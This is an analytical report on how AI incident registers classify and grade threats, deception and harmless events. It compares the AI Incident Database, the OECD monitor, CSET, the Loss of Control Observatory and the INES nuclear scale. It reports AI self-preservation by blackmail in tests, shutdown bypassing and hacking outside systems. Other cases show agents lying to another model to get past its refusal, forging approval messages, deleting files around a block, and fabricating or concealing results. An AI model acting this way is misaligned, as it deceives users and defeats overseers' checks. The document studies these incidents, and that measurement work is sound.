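The blackmail threats that Anthropic reported in May 2025 had no such victim. In its tests, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, but the company in the scenario was fictional. The AI Incident Database holds HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) as report 5267, and its page shows no associated incident. By contrast, the page for Hindustan Times' *Google's AI chatbot Gemini verbally abuses student, tells him ‘Please die’* (2024) links to incident 845, which records the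 message to Reddy. The lack of a linked incident implies that the editors treat the blackmail report as an issue, though that word doesn't appear on its page. They seem to have treated another safety-test finding the same way, since the page for The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) also shows no associated incident.

The OECD's monitor reached much the same result. Its entry *AI Models Defy Shutdown* covers the blackmail threats together with experiments in which models bypassed shutdown commands, and labels them a hazard because no direct harm had occurred but harm was plausible. The entry nevertheless lists workers as affected and psychological harm among the harm types. For the blackmail threats, these fields can only describe what might happen to a real engineer, since the one Claude threatened was a character in a test. Anyone who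 counted harm types across the monitor without separating incidents from hazards would therefore include psychological harm that had not occurred.

A later entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors*, applies the same hazard label to blackmail and deception by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations. The label can cover actions as well as statements. During a benchmark test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being evaluated and decrypted the answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* calls this a hazard because the event harmed no people, infrastructure, rights or property.

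However, a test can produce an incident if it has effects outside the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The AI Incident Database recorded this disclosure as three incidents, numbered 1627 to 1629. The first record lists unidentified companies as harmed, and these companies were real, unlike the engineer in the blackmail scenario.

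### Similar facts with different labels

The OECD's monitor was less consistent about those breaches. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), from 30 July, labels them an incident on the grounds that breaking into an organisation's systems is a direct harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), from eleven days later, describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking outside companies during security tests, yet labels the hacks a hazard. Its summary mentions "cybersecurity breaches", but the explanation below it states that "no realized harm or incident is described".

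The contradiction probably comes from how the monitor works. One model labels an event from a summary or from individual articles, while another writes the published summary from the top three articles. The explanation for the hazard label refers to an article about warnings of uncontrollable AI and the need for regulation. Such an article may mention the breaches only in passing, or not at all, so the label may fit the article but not the event.

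On the same day, the monitor added an incident entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (OECD, 2026), about tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the entry's explanation, some attacks did no damage, but "the unauthorized access and attempts to cause harm" were enough to count as an incident. Unauthorised access may well be a harm in itself, but the OECD defines an attempt that causes no harm as a hazard, so the classifying model appears to have applied a looser standard than the one it was given.

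In September the OECD added another entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), about the breaches at the same three organisations. By then the coverage had moved on to Anthropic's response. Anyone counting entries would count these breaches at least twice.

For statements, the most revealing example is research that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published in September 2025 on models that covertly deceive people. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) labels the event a hazard, as it does most of the articles in the entry. But the monitor labelled an article by the Indian outlet MediaNama an incident, on the ground that tests had already demonstrated the harms. It also labelled one TechCrunch story a hazard on TechCrunch's own site but "complementary information"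 on Yahoo Finance and RocketNews, a category that the OECD's description of its method doesn't mention. If the copies had the same text, journalists' choice of emphasis can't explain that difference. A model used for classification may give different labels when the evidence is close to the boundary between categories.

The OECD monitor gave deception outside the laboratory a stricter label. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study from the Loss of Control Observatory that documented nearly 700 cases. The monitor classified it as an incident, counting both spreading false information and deleting emails without permission as realised harms. But it classified one article about the study, from The Cool Down, as a hazard, with the explanation that there was no direct harm. The AI Incident Database's guide suggests that an aggregate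 study that doesn't identify individual cases is an issue, but that any case the editors can identify could be an incident if it passes the five questions.

One oddly labeled article rarely changes the majority vote, but the vote offers no protection when most journalists frame an event in the same misleading way. These examples are too few to estimate how often the monitor errs, but they suggest caution about small differences in its totals, particularly for threats and deception, where the evidence of harm is often limited.

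### CSET's levels and AIAAIC's records

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a scheme for annotating events that others have collected. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, define an AI harm as a harm event or harm issue that an entity experiences and that one can link directly to an AI system's behaviour. The levels are as follows:

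- In a **harm event**, harm definitely occurred.
- In a **harm issue**, harm did not occur, but there was a reasonable probability that it could have.
- A **harm near-miss** is a harm issue in which the potential for harm was imminent.

CSET classifies a near miss as an issue, whereas the AI Incident Database classifies near harm as an incident, so "issue" means something different in each scheme. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's definition of an issue with the OECD's definition of a hazard. This would reduce the inconsistency, but the database would still classify near misses as incidents, while the OECD would classify them as hazards.

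CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped. Not all of them met its definition of AI harm; in the information and communication sector, 59 of 82 did, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. An earlier version of the taxonomy included a field for whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred. Of the 100 incidents with that annotation, the database lists 41 as harm caused by the AI system, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. The database's editors had already accepted all 100 as incidents, so deciding whether an event belongs in a database is evidently easier than deciding how close it came to harm.

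That difficulty is probably worse for statement-only events, because any harm they do is nearly always intangible. CSET separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost money, from intangible harm, such as fear or damage to a company's reputation. Hoffmann and Frase use the example of a child who watches a violent video. An observer can see the child cry but can't see the harm, which might occur without tears. Paeth and colleagues found it "inherently difficult" to know whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or merely could have.

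AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) is an independent repository. The word "Controversies" suggests a wider scope than incidents alone, since a chatbot's threat can cause a public row without harming anyone. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2023) compares how such databases describe events. AIAAIC's fields include the year, country, sector and operator, while the AI Incident Database has separate fields for the system's developer and the party responsible for it. These fields help readers find an event and see who was involved, but they don't show how close it came to causing harm.

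### The three events under each scheme

The table applies the written definitions to the invented events. It leaves out AIAAIC, because its fields do not sort events by harm.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event A:** an agent threatens to delete backups | Issue; an incident if the threat injured the operator psychologically or forced a costly change of plan | Hazard; an incident if the threat caused one of the listed harms | Harm issue; a harm event if the operator definitely suffered harm |
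| **Event B:** an agent plans to hide a failed test, then reports it | Outside scope, or an issue if someone publishes it as a concern | Hazard at most | Harm issue at most |
| **Event C:** an assistant falsely claims to have saved files | Issue or product error; an incident if the user was about to lose the files | Hazard | Near-miss if the loss was imminent; otherwise a harm issue at most |

On the bare facts, none of the schemes classifies any of these events as an incident or a harm event. The agent's access to the backups in Event A suggests near harm, but the AI Incident Database requires something independent to have prevented the harm, and nobody knows why the agent did nothing. The case for near harm would be much stronger if the operator had revoked the agent's access just as it began to delete files, although the agent would then have done more than threaten.

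Event B could no longer lead to harm once the agent had reported the failure. It could be a hazard only as a sign that the agent may hide a later failure.

Whether Event C counts as near harm depends on what the user was about to do. Atherton and McGregor's example of near harm in a scam is a victim who is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. Event C came about as close to harm if the user was about to delete the only other copy of the files and happened to check the folder first. If the check was routine and the originals were still open on the screen, the user was never in much danger, though the transcript could be identical in both cases.

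### Should a database require harm?

One argument for requiring harm is that a database without this requirement would be hard to maintain and to search. McGregor and colleagues warned that manual work on every separate event would quickly overwhelm the editors doing it. Language models make false statements all the time, so a database that recorded each one would be mostly a log of software defects, and readers would struggle to find the deaths and ruined reputations.

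A harm threshold also makes totals easier to interpret. The number of threats on record depends heavily on how hard people look for them. A company could run one blackmail scenario a thousand times and record hundreds of threats, while a competitor that ran no tests would record none. If each threat counted as an incident, the company that tested would look more dangerous. Repeating an experiment doesn't increase the harm to real people, so counts of harm are more likely to reflect what AI systems are doing in the world.

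A harm threshold removes one large source of noise, but counts from different databases are still not very comparable. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present the database's counts as safety rates without a sound measure of how much people use the systems. They expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and events covered in English. Hoffmann and Frase note that the totals in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC differ substantially, which they attribute to different definitions of AI harm and different ways of collecting cases.

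Critics can object that the exclusions remove the events that come early enough to be useful. The AI Incident Database exists to make similar failures less likely to recur. If one agent threatens its operator in March and another deletes someone's backups in June, it would have been useful to know about the threat in April, but it did not yet count as an incident then.

The issue tier partly addresses this objection, since the HuffPost story about blackmail is in the database and anyone can find it. But an issue is essentially a stored article. When editors create an incident, they write their own description, choose a date, and tag the people harmed and the systems involved. A researcher who wanted to know whether threats against operators were becoming more common could search and sort incidents by these details, but would probably have to read the issues one at a time. Adding a few standard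 details to issues, such as who received the statement and whether the system could have acted on it, would take less work than creating full incident records and would not change the incident count.

It would not help with events that never become public. Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend largely on published reports, and an operator has little reason to tell a journalist about a threat that came to nothing. AI companies do publish their test results, so the threats that reach these databases are likely to come disproportionately from experiments. Those threats are the easiest to dismiss because the scenarios are artificial.

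## What does a register find when it does not require harm?

Users make some threats and false claims public by posting screenshots, without a journalist's involvement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects such posts from the social network X in its Loss of Control Observatory. It counts evidence that an AI system acted against people's wishes or hid something from them, whether or not harm followed. Most of the posts come from ordinary use, so the observatory relies much less on companies' experiments than the news databases do.

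Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who built the first version, count what they call "scheming-related incidents". Scheming requires both misalignment (an unintended goal) and covertness, but a scheming-related incident requires only one of them. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop qualifies, and so does a chatbot that lies about where it got an answer.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

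The first study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A program searched X for posts that combined an AI term with either a word suggesting misbehaviour, such as "fabricate" or "bypass", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes". Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted transcripts rather than opinions.

| Stage | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
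|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of X | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Quick screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Merging of posts about the same event | 698 incidents | 78% |

The researchers told the screening model to let doubtful posts through, since a later stage could still reject them. But they told the scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read each post and its images, to choose the lower score in doubtful cases.

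Software first grouped posts with similar descriptions to merge duplicates, since people can keep posting about one story on X for weeks. It then combined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their descriptions were at least loosely similar. One case, in which an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software made mistakes, such as combining six separate cases of Claude deleting data into one. The researchers split wrongly combined cases by hand, but they checked only groups of three or more posts, so the total of 698 may be slightly too high or too low.

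### What a score of 5 means

The score describes how strong and credible the evidence is that scheming-related behaviour occurred. A post gets a 3 if an ordinary mistake is at least as plausible an explanation as scheming, and a 4 if the behaviour is unusual but the evidence is incomplete or innocent explanations remain plausible. It gets a 5 if the transcript is clear and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Scores of 7 and above require something that would concern a sceptical expert, such as a plan with several steps or notable concealment.

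The scoring prompt tells the model to reject or heavily mark down several kinds of post:

- ordinary errors and invented facts, unless the invention seems to serve a goal;
- refusals and warnings that the developer intended;
- complaints about political bias;
- jailbreaks and other cases where the user engineered the behaviour;
- extended role-play about sentience or "breaking free", and posts by users who seem paranoid;
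- advertising, scams and jokes.

Experiments normally score no more than 5, and the researchers then remove them from the count. A post without a transcript should score 0, but at least one was still counted. It was an email exchange about an agent that had published malicious software packages.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a post attacking the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh.

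The observatory rates harm on a separate scale, so these scores don't rank incidents by seriousness. A 5 can mean a trivial lie with excellent evidence or a worrying one with an incomplete screenshot. The total depends heavily on the threshold. Three-quarters of the incidents score exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, and a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts scored each post, and nine language models each scored the same posts three times. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement of the nine models with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was the most consistent from one run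 to the next.

This is decent evidence that the model applies the scale roughly as an expert would. It does not show that the model scores better than a person, because the consensus was usually an average of two people's scores, which varies less than one person's scores. The researchers also chose the best model using the same 52 posts, which tends to make its results look better than they are.

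A more serious problem is that relevant posts are rare. The model rejected about 182,500 of the screened posts. If it wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 400, those errors would account for more than half of the 895 reports, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect that error rate. Nothing suggests that the model makes errors this often. An expert review of a few hundred randomly chosen accepted posts would give a much better estimate of how many of the 698 are real.

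### Which of the incidents are only statements?

Many of the published examples involve actions, such as deleted databases and agents that gave themselves extra permissions. Others consist mainly of words. The table applies the working rule, a test of whether anything changed beyond the message and its reader's mind.

| Case | What the system did | Statement-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and the stored memory | Hid how it knew about a user's experience | Yes |
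| Grok's review queues | Invented a process for handling a user's edits | Yes at first; doubtful after months |
| The trading test | An AI made up win rates and profits for a test it never ran | Yes, unless the user traded on them |
| The dashboard | A coding agent said it had fixed a bug, then made up data so that the fix seemed to work | The claim, yes; planting the data, no |
| The video transcript | Claude Code gave Gemini a false reason to transcribe a video | No; the reader was a program, and it complied |
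| The forged approval | Claude wrote itself a message approving a deployment, then deployed the site and deleted files | No |

The Gemini case is the clearest. Gemini hid that it had used stored information about the user's work with Alembic, a database tool, and presented the knowledge as a logical inference. This false claim didn't change the stored information, so it could affect only what the user believed. Gemini also carried out the plan from its reasoning text when it answered, so the evidence includes the answer as well as the reasoning.

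Grok made up details, including waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, about edits the user was submitting to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It admitted the misrepresentation when the user confronted it. On a strict reading, the case passes the rule because the user lost no files or money. But someone who spends months preparing edits for a queue that does not exist has lost time by relying on a false claim. The first reply was a statement-only event, but by the end the episode looks more like the reliance cases, with a real loss that is hard to quantify.

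The last two cases in the table show why the reader has to be a person. Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video, and Gemini refused on safety grounds. Claude Code then said the transcript was to help people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Had Gemini been a human colleague, Claude Code would have lied to someone who then made their own decision, but between two programs the false reason worked much like a password to get past the refusal.

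Forged approvals work the same way, and they appear again in the observatory's later reports. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) describes agents that inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent. One agent imitated its user's writing style to forge an instruction to delete a source code directory. A person reading the log would see a false statement, but the software around the agent may treat it as permission.

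None of the examples in the first study is a plain threat like the one in Event A, although "threatened" was among the search terms. This is only weak evidence that threats are rare, because the researchers chose most of their examples to match a list of behaviours already known from experiments, and that list did not include threats.

If the operator in Event A posted a screenshot, the threat would probably score at least 5, since the prompt lists self-preservation attempts as a form of misalignment. Event B would reach the observatory only if the product displayed the agent's reasoning and a user thought the abandoned plan worth posting. Even then, there would be little concealment to score, because the agent reported honestly. Event C would probably score below 5, because the scoring model must treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. However, the real case of the coding agent that lost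 a user's files was counted, perhaps because the agent had falsely confirmed the save twice.

These results differ unexpectedly from the news databases'. The observatory would probably leave out Event C, the closest of the three to a near miss, and include Event A, which harmed nobody as far as anyone knows. It selects for behaviour that looks deliberate, so an innocent mistake that nearly destroys someone's work does not qualify. A register that drops the harm requirement is therefore not simply a wider version of one that keeps it.

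### More misbehaviour, or more people posting it?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the study's first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Increased discussion of AI therefore does not seem to explain the rise on its own. Using a statistical model of the daily counts, the researchers estimated growth of about 47% a month. When they allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, the trend was weaker but still clear, which works out to roughly 27% a month.

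The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three things: how often people use AI systems, how often the systems misbehave when used, and how often someone notices the misbehaviour and posts good evidence of it. The observatory measures only this product, so a rise in its count does not by itself show that AI systems were becoming more deceptive. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise 4.8-fold without any change in how the systems behave.

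Nobody outside the AI companies knows the first of these numbers, which would be the denominator of an incident rate. Agent use probably grew fast, since OpenClaw and several models built for coding were released during the study period. The comparison with general chatter does not correct for this, because people can complain about AI without running an agent, so agent use could grow much faster than the complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changed reporting habits could explain the rise, and that their method can't reliably track a model's propensity to scheme.

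The near-doubling reported for July 2026, from 158 incidents to 306, should also be read with caution because June was a low month. June averaged about 5.3 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the original study. July's average of 9.9 only returned the count to its early-spring level. The record came in the 30 days to 7 August, when the observatory found 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. According to Sina, the previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March.

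If the observatory kept its method the same, the count roughly halved between March and June and then recovered. That pattern is easier to explain by changes in which products people were using, or in how interested they were in posting about them, than by a steady increase in models' tendency to deceive, which would not make the count fall. A new model that behaves better or worse than the one it replaced could also move the count.

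The running total reached 1,664 on 9 August, but it may include incidents from before 2026. At least 65 of the original 698 incidents date from 2025, and the text of Sina's report gives no starting date for the total. Sina's headline and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) both assign all 1,664 incidents to 2026.

Relying on X also affects which events are recorded. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, which they encountered at work. Developers run coding agents, read logs and recognise odd behaviour, whereas a patient or pupil who receives a false answer may never find out. Many professionals can't post what they see because their employers' work is confidential. This suggests that the count is far below the true number of events and over-represents coding mishaps.

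Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the two companies' models. This number can't be compared directly with the number of posts on X, because the episodes are a different kind of event and some come from testing. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that public posts capture a small part of what developers could see in their own records if they looked.

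A register of concealment that users have noticed also misses the concealment they don't notice, and a wider search would not fix this. If Gemini had left no trace of its plan and given a more convincing account, the user would have had nothing to post. A falling count could therefore mean that models have become more honest or better at hiding things.

These problems matter much less for single cases. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a model can invent a review process in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, as expected, since it requires harm and depends on news.

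News reports of the totals can easily obscure this difference. The OECD's monitor entered the July count as a single incident and described the harms as "direct and significant", mentioning cyberattacks on individuals. The observatory stressed that most of its cases did no significant harm, although a growing share were rated more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. The OECD's label may well fit some of the July cases, but it does not describe the collection as a whole.

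### Do harmless events predict harmful ones?

The main reason to count events that did no harm is that they may be precursors, minor events that indicate a higher chance of a serious one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the damage an agent does depends on its inclination to misbehave and on what people have entrusted to it. When an agent gets around a block on deleting files today, somebody loses their photographs, but the same inclination could be disastrous in an agent that runs part of a power grid. If agents are going to receive more important work, it makes sense to detect the inclination while its consequences are still small.

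They compare this to aviation, where reports of near misses reveal a weakness before it causes a crash. Common Dreams reports a second comparison, to how governments track disease outbreaks. Both comparisons depend on small and large events having the same source. Near misses and collisions between aircraft plainly do, since they begin in the same way. It is less obvious that a chatbot's invented ticket number has anything in common with a loss of control.

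Specialists in workplace safety have argued about a similar assumption for decades. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, with the severe accidents at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies and produced a triangle with different numbers. Many employers concluded from both triangles that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths.

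That lesson does not follow from the ratios. Minor accidents could outnumber deaths by any factor and still have different causes, so a factory could eliminate cut fingers and be no less likely to explode. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, also objected that Heinrich's original records are not available to check. The standard example of minor and major accidents having different causes is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP's personal injury rates had been improving, but they reflected slips and falls, which have little to do with the pressure in a tank. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had wrongly taken the improvement as a sign that its refineries were under control.

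Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and reported in 2018 that those with more low-severity incidents did have a higher probability of a later death. The more severe kinds of incident were better predictors. Whether the data formed a neat triangle depended on how they divided incidents by severity. So minor events can predict severe ones, but the fixed ratio is unreliable, and a count that combines events with different causes may predict very little.

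For AI systems, this suggests asking whether the process behind each event could produce something worse. The process behind forged approvals plausibly could. An agent that writes its own permission to delete a directory has defeated a check, and the same method would work on a check that protects something more valuable. False reports of finished work are similar, because the same lie would be dangerous if the agent were doing a more important job. Grok's review queues are less convincing as a precursor. A model trained on a lot of customer-service text could produce ticket numbers because they usually come next in such text, with no aim that would carry over to another setting.

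On this view, the total of 1,664 is a poor warning sign, and a rise in forged approvals alone would be a better one, even if there were far fewer of them. Nobody can yet turn either count into a probability of a catastrophic incident. Heinrich and Bird had severe injuries to compare with the minor ones, but the original study found no catastrophic incidents, so there is no ratio to estimate.

Treating a count as a target also creates a risk of underreporting. When managers reward low injury figures, some workers stop reporting injuries. Similarly, a company under pressure to reduce its number of embarrassing transcripts could make its models more honest, or it could hide their reasoning from users. Hiding the reasoning would remove cases like Gemini's from the register without changing what the models do.

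A proper test would follow the same systems over time, as Yorio and Moore followed the same mines. The observatory gathers single posts from many users and removes their names to protect their privacy, so it can't easily show whether an agent that lied to its user later destroyed something. The companies that run the models could check, because they hold logs of both kinds of event.

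## How can an event without consequences be given a severity?

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels for how bad an event was or could have been. It should help someone with time to investigate only ten of the observatory's 1,664 incidents choose the ten that matter most. But the best-known scales for AI events rate only harm that has already happened. A threat to delete a company's backups gets the lowest rating if nothing follows, whether it comes from a chatbot with no tools or an agent that holds the password.

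### Scales of realised harm

The prompt that Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote for the observatory's scoring model defines seven levels of harm, separate from the evidence score.

| Level | Name | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No adverse consequences |
| 1 | Very low | A departure from what people wanted that needed no remedy |
| 2 | Low | Routine corrective work |
| 3 | Medium | Non-routine work, such as escalation or specialist help |
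| 4 | High | Severe or disruptive effects, with significant harm |
| 5 | Very high | Widespread, severe and persistent harm to large populations |
| 6 | Catastrophic | Global and irrecoverable harm |

Event B, in which an agent planned to hide a failed test but then reported it, gets a 0. So does Event A if the operator ignores the threat to the backups. Under the definition of level 0, the behaviour itself may still have deserved a response, but the scale has no place to record how much a harmless event matters.

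The response to an event can also raise its level, because level 3 covers work to prevent harm as well as work to limit it. If the operator in Event A revokes the agent's password, which is a routine precaution, the event is arguably a 2. If the organisation brings in a security specialist for two days, the event is arguably a 3, even though the agent did the same thing. The definitions refer to consequences that "required" a response, which should rule out overreactions, but nobody can tell whether a threat required two days of specialist work without knowing how likely the agent was to carry it out.

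The prompt is also inconsistent, because it defines seven levels but allows only five in the answer: none, low, medium, high and very high. There is no catastrophic option, which hardly matters because the study found no catastrophes. The lack of a "very low" option matters more here, since many statement-only events would fall on the boundary between no consequences and trivial ones.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has rated 1,600 of them. Each incident is rated on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 categories of harm. Ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss, come from CSET's taxonomy. The project added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true)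 and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The categories of psychological and epistemic harm suit statements well. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, for instance, could get a rating for psychological harm. However, "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a threat that slightly worried an operator gets the same rating as one that nobody read, or one whose effects no journalist asked about.

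The tracker's method makes this hard to fix. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model first summarises the reports about an incident and identifies the harms, then rates the severity of those harms in response to a second request. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications, so the second request leaves it out. That is sensible for rating damage, but for Event A the second request would contain an empty list of harms and nothing about the agent's access to the backups.

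Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, a large difference on a five-point scale. These differences were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, and most harm from statements is qualitative.

### How far do experts agree on severity?

The project has since compared models with people more formally. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on 10 incidents, one from each of seven domains of AI risk and a second from each of the three most common domains. They rated each incident's severity in ten categories of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings, and classified its cause, domain, subdomain and EU AI Act risk tier. The reviewers then settled their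 differences, and the project compared eight language models with their consensus.

Before that discussion, the reviewers' agreement on harm severity was only 0.31, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. The observatory's two experts had reached 0.70 on the same measure when they scored the strength of evidence. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

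The models did less well on the EU tiers. The reviewers had agreed at 0.56, but four of the eight models did worse than chance. The project then tried five clarifications to the prompt. With all of them in place, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

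The reviewers agreed so little on severity that matching them is not much of an achievement. The measure itself may partly explain the low figure. Most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably negligible, and kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. The project also used only ten incidents, and it refined its prompt on the same ten that it used for the final comparison. It plans a larger study and intends to hold back some incidents for checking.

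The pilot did not test how well people or models rate events without harm or near harm, which is the main question for statement-only events. All ten of its incidents came from a database that requires one or the other. The reviewers also used ten categories, while the tracker now has 13, so the pilot presumably left out psychological and epistemic harm.

### Scales of lost control

Some researchers rate events by how far people have lost control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, define loss of control as a state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators of this risk, including deception, manipulation and self-preserving behaviour, and define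 six levels:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any indicator.
- **Level 1:** indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated cases occur in deployment, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** cases in deployment form consistent patterns, or two or more indicators occur together in one system.
- **Level 4:** cases are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, systems conceal things strategically and measurable harm has occurred.
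- **Level 5:** control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures don't work and harm occurs at scale.

An event can reach level 3 without harming anyone, so statements can be rated. A threat in a laboratory fits level 1, and an isolated threat in deployment fits level 2. Event A might fit level 3 because its threat meets two indicators: it is an attempt to avoid replacement and an attempt to manipulate the operator. Level 4 is harder to apply because the schema joins its conditions with semicolons and an "and/or", so it is unclear whether strategic concealment would be enough without harm.

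But these levels describe the general state of AI, so they can't rank two events against each other. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend them for warning policymakers and companies, and take no position on the current level. The observatory's cases already seem to fit level 3, since similar behaviour appears across many products and users. If so, another threat like the one in Event A wouldn't change the level, no matter how serious it was.

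*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It places 12 scenarios from the research literature on these two axes and derives three degrees from them. A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. **Bounded loss of control** can cause great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

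The lowest degree, a deviation, involves at least some inconvenience, so a statement with no effect falls below it. Event C probably qualifies as a deviation because the user had to save the files again. Event A qualifies if the threat made work for the operator, but Event B does not qualify.

Deviation is also too broad a category to help an operator decide which of two threats to investigate first. Its upper limit is the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events, so it covers everything from an afternoon of lost work to a very expensive industrial accident. That breadth is reasonable for people who worry about national emergencies, and Stix and colleagues want to prevent false alarms about events that fall short of loss of control.

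### Counting the safeguards that are left

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. In 1990, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The Chernobyl accident is a 7, the Three Mile Island accident is a 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person is a 4.

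Most nuclear safety events have no consequences. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), a scale based only on consequences would put every such event at level 0 and "would be of no real value" for comparing them. INES therefore also rates damage to defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause an accident.

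The method depends on the type of site. For an operating reactor, raters consider whether anything tested the safeguards, how likely such a test was, and how badly the safeguards had degraded. For a research reactor or a shut-down reactor, raters estimate the worst consequences if every safeguard failed, then count the independent layers that were still working. They can raise the rating by one level if the failures had a common cause, or if the event revealed problems with procedures or safety culture.

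An event without consequences can't be rated above level 3, and it can reach level 3 only at a site where an accident of level 5 or above could happen if every safeguard failed. This cap ensures that a near miss is never rated above a death.

One could rate Event A in much the same way. The layers between the agent and the loss of the backups might include access controls, a monitor that checks commands, a person who approves deletions, and a second copy that the agent can't reach. If the agent has full access and none of the other layers exists, only its own behaviour protects the backups, and the event deserves a high rating. A second copy in another building would lower the rating. This method is attractive because an auditor can list the layers from the system's configuration without deciding what the agent meant.

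The allowance for common causes is especially relevant to AI because copies of a model share the faults left by its training. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may therefore not be an independent layer.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because an AI agent may look for a way around a safeguard, which a corroded valve cannot do. The observatory recorded a system that was blocked from deleting files and found a different way to delete them. An agent like that could get past several layers of protection that would each stop an accident. A threatening agent may resemble an intruder more than a valve, and the IAEA excludes malicious acts and security events from INES.

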